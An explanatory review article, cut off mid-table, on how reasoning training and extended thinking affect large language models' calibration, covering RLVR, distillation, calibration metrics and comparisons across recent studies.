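# Does Extended Thinking Make Reasoning Models Better or Worse Calibrated?

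## Confidence, calibration and reasoning models

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. People who cannot check an answer themselves have little besides the model's confidence to judge it by, so it matters whether extended thinking makes that confidence more or less reliable.

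Published results differ, but they can both be right because the studies made different comparisons. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models express their confidence better than ordinary chat models do. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured reasoning models against perfect calibration and found them typically overconfident, and more so after deeper reasoning. Both teams asked models to write down their confidence.

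### From base model to reasoning model

To make a chat model, developers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably answer requests. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, trains it further on requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People choose between responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

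Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for the last stage of its training recipe, after instruction tuning and preference training of Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. In a single training step, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model writes several candidate solutions to a question, and a verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An update to the model's weights then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

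The best-documented large application is R1. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first applied reinforcement learning straight to a base model, with no instruction tuning at all, and called the result R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts of up to 32,768 tokens, a limit the team later doubled. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each attempt against the others for the same question:

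$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the extra reward that DeepSeek gave for correct formatting. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning traces grew steadily longer, with more checking and more exploring of alternatives, although DeepSeek did not reward length. It did not reward expressing doubt either, and a lucky guess earned as much as a sound derivation, which is the usual reason for suspecting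 that RLVR causes overconfidence.

R1's training combined more methods than R1-Zero's. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand conversational examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on reasoning and non-reasoning data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that partly used reward models for helpfulness and safety. A calibration result for R1 therefore can't be attributed to RLVR alone.

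Distillation is a cheaper way to train a reasoning model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and did not run reinforcement learning on these smaller models. They write long traces because they learned to imitate them. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is among the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested, and its calibration cannot directly show the effect of reinforcement learning.

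### Three places to look for confidence

Stated confidence is a probability or phrase that the model writes about its own answer; many papers call it verbalized confidence. Mei and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 100. Yoon and colleagues offered ten bins running from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The method takes almost no extra compute and works on closed models. But the stated confidence is itself generated text, and nothing in ordinary training ties it to whether the answer is correct.

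Answer-token probability comes from inside the model. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of "B" can serve as confidence in option B. Providers of closed reasoning models generally hide these numbers. A free-form answer can also be worded in many ways, and the probability is spread over all of them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath's team, at the AI company Anthropic, avoided this problem by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false, and reading off the probability of "True", which they call P(True). A reasoning model has often settled on an answer in its trace before writing it out, and the probability is then close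 to 1 whether or not the answer is correct.

Researchers can estimate confidence from agreement among sampled answers, without access to the model's internals or asking it for a number. They sample the same question several times and use the share of matching final answers as the confidence, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. Generating ten traces instead of one takes a lot more compute when each runs to thousands of tokens. Agreement also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a misconception that appears in every sample gets a confidence of 1.0.

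These signals can differ for the same answer. A model might state 90% confidence in an answer, assign the answer's tokens a probability of 0.999, and give that answer in only six of ten samples. Whether a model is calibrated is therefore a well-defined question only for a specific signal.

### Scoring ten answers

Take ten invented answers, six of them right, with confidence at three levels.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Difference |
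|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. With one bin per row, the ten answers give an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. The overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06, because the model is overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when it is low, and the errors partly cancel. Putting all ten answers in one bin lowers the ECE to 0.06 as well. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins, while Mei and colleagues used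 bins of equal width. Because ECE depends on the bins and papers choose them differently, small differences in ECE between papers mean very little.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

For the ten answers, this comes to 2.46 / 10 = 0.246. The one wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence accounts for 0.81 of the 2.46, about a third.

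AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\ \sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

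Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 of them and ties in 8, so the AUROC is (11 + 8/2)/24, or 0.625, a little better than guessing.

If the model had instead given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, a perfect score, and its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly better than before. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and the confidences would not help anyone decide which answers to double-check. AUROC, in turn, does not measure calibration, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. Yoon and colleagues report all three metrics for this reason.

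### How accuracy leaks into calibration error

A model that states 95% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.55 on questions it gets right 40% of the time. If easier questions or more skill raised its accuracy to 80%, its ECE would fall to 0.15 and its Brier score would fall from about 0.54 to 0.18. Its confidence would still carry no information about which answers are wrong, so its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases. For a constant confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the ECE is $|c - a|$ and the Brier score is $(c - a)^2 + a(1 - a)$.

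Real models come close to this caricature. Mei and colleagues correlated accuracy with the ECE of stated confidence across five benchmarks. The coefficient was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, close to −1 for R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only five benchmarks, the exact values deserve little weight, but one would expect this pattern if confidence stays high while accuracy varies. ECE does not have to fall as accuracy rises. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between the two across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, when they used a base model's answer-token probabilities.

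Higher accuracy can also make a training method seem to improve calibration more than it does. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen3 models lowered ECE slightly, to 0.135, and left AUROC roughly unchanged at 0.809. The paper attributes the lower ECE to a rise in accuracy, which mechanically narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the calibration problem.

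Thinking raises accuracy most on problems that take several steps, such as mathematics, so a lower ECE is least informative there. Measuring AUROC as well helps, but accuracy gains can affect it too, because once thinking has fixed the easy mistakes, the remaining wrong answers are a different and probably harder set. It also helps to test models on questions where thinking barely changes accuracy, which is why Yoon and colleagues included two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA.

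### What chat models had already shown

By 2023, research on chat models had found that training after pretraining can harm calibration. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that calibration was good in the largest on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and better still when the prompt included a few worked examples. But replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was also poorly calibrated without examples.

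Kadavath's team also tested a model after RLHF. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but using a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three different tests. This divides the model's raw scores by 2.5 before they become probabilities, which flattens the distribution. RLHF had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without scrambling their order. The team warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that this kind of adjustment couldn't fix, and reasoning models have since provided a test of that concern.

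OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the effect famous. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the ECE of the model's answer probabilities was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training, roughly ten times worse. Mei and colleagues print the first figure as 0.7 but describe it as lower than the ECE of every reasoning model they tested, so they evidently meant 0.7%.

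It is less clear which stage of training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributed the harm to instruction tuning, especially on synthetic data, and found that RLHF afterwards added little further harm. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributed the overconfidence to preference training, and reduced it by fine-tuning the finished model on knowledge from the relevant domain. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributed the harm to both instruction tuning and RLHF.

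Because models' answer probabilities were poorly calibrated, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried asking for confidence in words. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on three sets of questions, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities and often cut ECE by half, though those probabilities were a weak baseline. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), summarizing later work, notes that stated confidence is also too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express certainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. A reasoning model is in this position when it rates its answer after thousands of tokens of its own argument.

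### Four comparisons that look alike

Studies of whether "reasoning" helps calibration make at least four different comparisons, and each isolates something different.

Comparing two separate models is the most common-sense approach and the hardest to interpret. Yoon and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen and two other reasoning models with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with the same backbone. Sharing a backbone removes some differences, but the fine-tuning data, any reinforcement learning and the trace itself can still all vary at once.

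Switching thinking on or off in a hybrid model leaves its weights unchanged. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning a thinking model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning traces, using an empty thinking block in those without. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller Qwen3 models inherit both modes from the largest ones through fine-tuning and distillation. Answering with thinking off is therefore also a trained behaviour, and the model can still reason in that mode. When Yoon and colleagues instructed both modes to work step by step, Qwen3 with thinking off did so in the shorter style of an ordinary chat model.

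Varying the thinking budget leaves thinking on but changes how much the model does. Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. With Qwen3, the software can also cut the trace short and insert a line telling the model to answer now. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the model can do this without specific training. A long trace cut short differs from one planned to be short, and a budget of zero can also differ from turning thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video, gave several models the thinking prompt with an empty thought. Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate that way than with thinking switched off.

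Testing one model before and after reinforcement learning comes closest to isolating the effect of the training. Even then, the training usually lengthens the trace and raises accuracy, so a change in ECE has several possible causes. The "before" model may also have already had reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 models in *Know When You're Wrong*, for example, had already been trained with GRPO, according to the paper.

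## Stated confidence of reasoning models compared with chat models

Reasoning models usually state better calibrated confidence than chat models with the same backbone. On factual questions, they improve on the chat models by stating lower confidence. On mathematics and science, they mostly state about the same confidence but answer more questions correctly, which lowers their calibration error.

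### Matched pairs at 32 billion parameters

Yoon and colleagues ran the widest matched comparison, with six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters. They compared three of them (R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and Skywork's OR1-Preview) to Qwen2.5-Instruct, a chat model with the same backbone. They also compared GLM-Z1 to GLM-4, EXAONE-Deep to EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, and Qwen3 with thinking on to the same model with thinking off. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets: the factual sets TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two hard multiple-choice exams.

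The researchers told every model to reason its way to an answer, assess its confidence in that answer step by step, and pick one of the ten confidence bins. R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely did the confidence assessment, so the researchers forced them to by inserting the opening words of a self-assessment at the end of the trace and letting the model continue. To check whether this extra round gave those models an unfair advantage, the researchers also gave the chat models a second turn to reflect, but it helped little. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA worsened from 0.084 to 0.150, and all the reasoning models in this test still outperformed the chat models.

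Only four of 100 R1-Distill-Qwen traces discussed the model's own confidence without the inserted text. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of behaviours in reasoning traces, found that thinking models were no more likely than instruction-tuned models to assess their confidence, although answers were more often correct when a trace included such an assessment.

These are the results of Yoon and colleagues on the two factual sets, for the three backbones with separate chat and reasoning models:

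| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (chat) | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.795 | 0.470 | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 (chat) | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
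| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct (chat) | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

On NonambigQA all four reasoning models in the table were less accurate than their chat counterparts and still had lower ECE. Higher accuracy can't explain that, so their confidence must have dropped. A simple sum gives an idea of how far. A model's mean confidence is never higher than its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin:

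$$\text{mean confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

Mean confidence is not in the published table, but it can be calculated from the table's figures if the models were overconfident in every bin. That is plausible for models that get only half the questions right. On that assumption, mean confidence on NonambigQA was about 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 0.69 for R1-Distill-Qwen. It was about 0.89 and 0.78 for the GLM pair, and 0.81 and 0.74 for the EXAONE pair.

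On TriviaQA, more than 80% of Qwen2.5-Instruct's answers fell in the 85% and 95% confidence bins. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range of confidence levels, and its accuracy almost exactly matched its stated confidence when that was above 60%. However, its stated confidence rarely fell below 55%, which is too high for a dataset like NonambigQA.

The gains in AUROC are less certain than those in ECE. Across five new samples of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, R1-Distill-Qwen averaged an ECE of 0.051 against 0.100 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, with standard deviations of about 0.015. Its AUROC averaged 0.789 against 0.774, a difference smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.02. At the sampling temperature its developers recommend, its AUROC fell slightly below the chat model's. GLM-Z1's AUROC lead of 0.10 over GLM-4 on TriviaQA is much harder to attribute to chance.

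### Where the chat models did better

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better than the chat model on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 settings across six question sets. The three exceptions they discuss are all in AUROC. GLM-4 beat GLM-Z1 on the mathematical parts of both SuperGPQA (0.681 against 0.633) and MMLU-Pro (0.794 against 0.783), and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct beat EXAONE-Deep on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA (0.567 against 0.542).

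The count needs two corrections. There is a fourth exception, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094). The preprint also reports identical figures, to three decimal places, for QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking on all six datasets. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely, so one model's figures were probably copied by mistake, and the two should not count as separate evidence. Without these two models, the reasoning models have lower ECE in 20 of 24 settings and lower Brier scores in all 24.

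The team reported separate figures for Qwen3 in another test, where models chose a phrase such as "Almost certain" with no probability attached. On TriviaQA, Qwen3's ECE fell from 0.169 with thinking off to 0.079 with it on, and its AUROC rose from 0.673 to 0.778. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 points. Because the weights are the same in both modes, this is better evidence for an effect of thinking than any comparison between separate models.

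Yoon and colleagues attribute the AUROC exceptions to the multiple-choice format, which they say gives chat models an unearned advantage. A chat model that works out an answer and finds it among the options tends to report 95% confidence. If the answer is missing, it tends to pick the nearest option and report 85%. A missing answer is a good sign of a mistake, so the two confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones quite well, even though both are far too high.

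That explanation is only partly convincing. The cue helps a user decide which answers to check, wherever it came from, and the reasoning models saw the same options. Using only two confidence levels doesn't inflate AUROC either. Ties count half, so a finer scale lowers the score only if its extra distinctions rank wrong answers above right ones more than half the time. The reasoning models still scored lower, though the gaps are small enough that sampling noise may account for some of them.

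### The scale changes the result

More importantly, the reasoning models' advantage in ECE mostly disappeared on NonambigQA in an appendix robustness test where the models wrote a number such as 0.95 instead of picking a bin. R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.380, against 0.374 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, and Qwen3 scored almost the same with thinking on and off. GLM-Z1 was clearly worse than GLM-4, at 0.306 against 0.217. Only EXAONE-Deep kept a lead. On TriviaQA, all four reasoning models still had lower ECE, though R1-Distill-Qwen's lead shrank to 0.011.

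AUROC moved the other way. When the models stated confidence as a free number instead of choosing a bin, every reasoning model had a higher AUROC than its chat counterpart on both datasets. On NonambigQA, the leads ranged from 0.07 to 0.15 and were larger than with bins for three of the four pairs. The reasoning models were better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, but no better at choosing a sensible overall level of confidence.

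By the same calculation as before, R1-Distill-Qwen's mean confidence on NonambigQA is about 0.69 with labelled bins and 0.86 with free numbers. This 17-point difference is larger than the 13-point gap between the model and its chat counterpart in the main test. Yoon and colleagues regard free numbers as a poor way to elicit confidence and note that calibration got worse for both kinds of model. But many other studies and many users ask for free numbers, so the finding that reasoning models express more suitable levels of confidence depends partly on the question format.

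### Mathematics, science and the effect of accuracy

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) separated two stages of training that most comparisons combine. They tested Qwen2.5 chat models at 14 and 32 billion parameters, the R1 distillations of the same sizes, and models that other developers had made by running reinforcement learning on those distillations. The reinforcement learning models were DeepCoder-14B, trained on programming, and Skywork-32B, trained on mathematics. Skywork-32B appears as OR1-Preview in the previous comparison, so the two studies are not fully independent.

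The questions came from four sources: the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams (60 problems, five attempts at each), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), 1,500 questions from SuperGPQA, and LiveBench's logic puzzles. All models wrote out their reasoning and stated their confidence within a limit of 32,000 tokens. The results for the 32B models are below. The "accuracy + ECE" column is calculated from the published table and equals mean confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin.

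| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 0.097 | 0.752 | 0.85 | 0.695 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.657 | 0.240 | 0.90 | 0.813 |
| | Skywork-32B | 0.513 | 0.183 | 0.70 | 0.928 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.81 | 0.603 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.626 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.798 |
| | Skywork-32B | 0.636 | 0.174 | 0.81 | 0.790 |
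| SuperGPQA | Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 0.312 | 0.446 | 0.76 | 0.644 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.481 | 0.352 | 0.83 | 0.659 |
| | Skywork-32B | 0.504 | 0.298 | 0.80 | 0.665 |
| LiveBench | Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 0.427 | 0.472 | 0.90 | 0.556 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.733 | 0.152 | 0.89 | 0.777 |
| | Skywork-32B | 0.847 | 0.074 | 0.92 | 0.876 |

Distillation reduced ECE on AIME from 0.752 to 0.240 because accuracy rose much more than confidence. The chat model solved one problem in ten with a confidence of about 85%, while the distilled model solved two in three with a confidence of about 90%. The same thing happened on GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA. Over the four sets, distillation raised accuracy by 17 to 56 points and changed implied confidence by less than 8 points.

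Skywork-32B differs on AIME, where reinforcement learning cut its ECE further, to 0.183, although its accuracy was 14 points lower than the distilled model's, an odd result for a model trained on more mathematics. The improvement must have come from lower confidence, about 0.70 instead of 0.90. On GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA, implied confidence fell by about 3 points and accuracy rose by 1 or 2, so lower confidence accounts for somewhat more than half of the calibration gain. On LiveBench, the whole gain came from higher accuracy.

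DeepCoder-14B's implied confidence, by contrast, was within about a point of its distilled parent's on every set, so its lower ECE (0.222 against 0.342 on AIME) came almost entirely from getting more answers right. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves calibration beyond what distillation achieves, and that the improvement carries over to other subjects. This is correct for ECE, but the evidence that the training makes a model more aware of its own mistakes comes mainly from AUROC.

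The AUROC gains are substantial, and a higher success rate does not automatically raise AUROC. On AIME, AUROC rose from 0.695 for the chat model to 0.813 after distillation and 0.928 after reinforcement learning. On LiveBench, it rose from barely better than guessing to 0.876. The chat model's AIME figure is uncertain because only about 29 of its 300 answers were right, but AUROC also rises at 14B. It is also higher for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 than for its much larger chat model V3, at 0.942 and 0.798 on AIME. R1 is not simply V3 with more training, so that pair is weaker evidence about the cause.

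On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.67 for all eight models. Yoon and colleagues found values between 0.52 and 0.59 on the benchmark's non-mathematical questions. Thinking seems to help a model recognize its mistakes when it can check its work, but to help little when it lacks the necessary knowledge. Zeng and colleagues also found less consistent improvement on factual questions.

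They report one apparent drawback of distillation. On AIME, the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well low confidence identifies wrong answers, fell from 0.959 for the chat model to 0.753 for the distilled one. They suggest that the remaining errors had become harder to spot. But a model that assigned confidence at random would get a score equal to its error rate, which was about 0.90 for the chat model and 0.34 for the distilled one. Relative to these baselines, the distilled model's confidence was far more informative than the chat model's.

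### Overconfidence without a chat baseline

Mei and colleagues instead tested whether reasoning models' stated confidence is good enough to trust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini answered questions from five benchmarks and often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Gemini and o3-mini were the most overconfident, usually stating confidence between 85% and 100%. R1 was somewhat better, and Claude was better still. All four looked well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, older tests on which they score highly, but poorly calibrated on StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA. Asking for step-by-step analysis, or for several guesses with a confidence for each, did no better than asking for just an answer and a confidence.

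None of this contradicts the matched comparisons. R1-Distill-Qwen was badly overconfident on NonambigQA, where its stated confidence was roughly 69% and its accuracy was 49%, but it was still less overconfident than Qwen2.5-Instruct.

Neither the original version of Mei and colleagues' study nor the one published in March 2026 tests a chat model on the same questions with the same prompts. Their only figure for a model without reasoning training is the ECE of GPT-4 before RLHF, which came from a base model's answer probabilities. The study therefore shows that reasoning models are overconfident, but not that learning to reason made them so. Zeng and colleagues' results for chat models suggest that it did not. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence was about 81%, but it was right only 39% of the time.

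The close link that Mei and colleagues found between accuracy and ECE also appears outside reasoning models. The correlation calculated from the four Qwen2.5-32B results in the table above is −0.92, which is within the range they found, though four points are very few.

### Comparisons from 2026

Thinking has a modest advantage in newer matched tests. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-80B as graders of students' work. On RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers, the thinking version had an ECE of 0.142 and an accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 0.197 and 71.7% for the instruct version. Adding accuracy to ECE gives about 0.92 for the thinking version and 0.91 for the instruct version, so the two were probably about equally confident, and the thinking version was right more often. Thinking improved both accuracy and calibration on RiceChem,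 but this may not be typical of the paper's three datasets, because the paper describes a trade-off between the two measures for this pair of models.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models gave probabilities for 6,000 cases, half of them positive. Qwen3's Brier score was 0.297 with thinking and 0.334 without. Both are worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are much stronger models, also scored worse than 0.25, at 0.288 and 0.277.

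Claude Opus 5's probabilities were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.752. When positive and negative cases are equally common, the Brier score starts at 0.25, falls as the model separates the two groups, and rises as its probabilities stray from the observed frequencies. Separation lowered Claude Opus 5's score by 0.050, but miscalibration raised it by 0.079. Rescaling its probabilities could in principle remove most of that increase. Thinking doesn't always help on this task, either. Ibis0, whose probabilities were much better calibrated, had a Brier score of 0.193 without thinking and a worse score of 0.207 with it.

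Not every recent model is overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions covering spatial reasoning, arithmetic, word-for-word recall and facts a model cannot know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while a person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last with 0.367. The test did not compare any model with thinking on and off, so the ranking can't show how much thinking contributed.

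*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports another case of underconfidence, in which GPT-5.5 answered all 108 multiple-choice diagnostic questions correctly with a mean confidence of only 0.786. The paper also reports AUROCs of 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.644 for GPT-5-nano. These models differ in far more than reasoning, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano each made about six mistakes, too few for a reliable ranking.

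Some ways of asking for confidence can't reveal a difference between reasoning and chat models. In *AstroAlertBench*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had models classify 1,500 telescope alerts and grade their own explanations from 0 to 5. Thinking raised accuracy from 48.9% to 60.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 43.7% to 51.1% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 22.3% to 8.4% for Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model. Yet in 11 of the 13 runs, which included models with and without thinking, the models gave more than 90% of their own explanations an average grade of at least 4, so the grades carry little information about which classifications are right.

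The advantage of thinking may not extend to other confidence signals. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same weights with thinking on and off, using agreement among sampled answers as the signal. AUROC was slightly higher with thinking off in all four comparisons, for example 0.956 against 0.939 for a 32B model on familiar kinds of question. But the paper also reports that the non-thinking mode scored higher on only three of five individual datasets, and that across different models the reasoning models were very slightly ahead. Still, the same-weights comparison favours thinking for Qwen3's stated confidence and, if anything, favours non-thinking for agreement.

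Stated confidence may also track a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examined the part of chat models' stated confidence that their answer probabilities don't explain. This part predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain, but it generally predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance. The paper found the same pattern in reasoning models. Thinking could therefore raise a model's stated confidence by making it more committed to an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

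## How thinking changes confidence within a single answer

On factual questions, a reasoning model's stated confidence usually becomes more accurate as its trace goes on. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the model considering alternatives and going back over its work. Models often settle on an answer early, and a rival explanation is that they spend the rest of the trace justifying it, which would make them more confident whether or not the answer is right. But their confidence can still change in useful ways after they settle on an answer.

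### Cutting the trace short

Yoon and colleagues cut finished thinking traces at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of the tokens, and made the model answer from the part before the cut. They added the marker that ends thinking and then "Answer:", and recorded the model's answer and stated confidence. They used TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where cutting a trace hardly changes accuracy.

On NonambigQA, each extra tenth of the trace raised AUROC by about 0.010 for R1-Distill-Qwen, 0.022 for GLM-Z1 and 0.024 for EXAONE-Deep. EXAONE-Deep's ECE fell by 0.016 per tenth. Qwen3 with thinking on also improved, though the trend in its ECE was not statistically significant. The chat models mostly showed no significant trend, and where there was one, their calibration got worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were lowest with no reasoning.

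Some of the reasoning models' improvement comes from starting out poorly calibrated. With no trace, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.359 on NonambigQA, worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.297, probably because a model trained to think first is poorly suited to answering at once. By the end of the trace, its ECE was 0.195, well below Qwen2.5-Instruct's. The ECE fell because the model became less confident. Accuracy plus ECE, the rough measure of mean confidence used earlier, fell from 0.82 to 0.69 on NonambigQA and from 0.85 to 0.77 on TriviaQA.

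Yoon and colleagues give the example of asking R1-Distill-Qwen which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The model gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, wherever they cut the trace, but its confidence rose after it wrote that Cleisthenes had created the council and fell after it mentioned Pericles, another Athenian leader. Confidence rose again after the model rejected Pericles, and was highest after a final check for mixed-up details. This is one chosen example with a correct answer, so it shows that confidence can respond to the content of a trace, but not how often it does or whether it falls when the answer is wrong.

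### Removing parts of the trace

To find out which parts of the trace matter, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces in three ways and had the model answer again. In one version, they removed the self-assessment that they had earlier forced the model to write. For the other two, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to remove either hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" or alternatives and backtracking. Accuracy stayed within a point of the original in all three versions.

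| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | Brier | AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| No self-assessment | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.247 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.784 |
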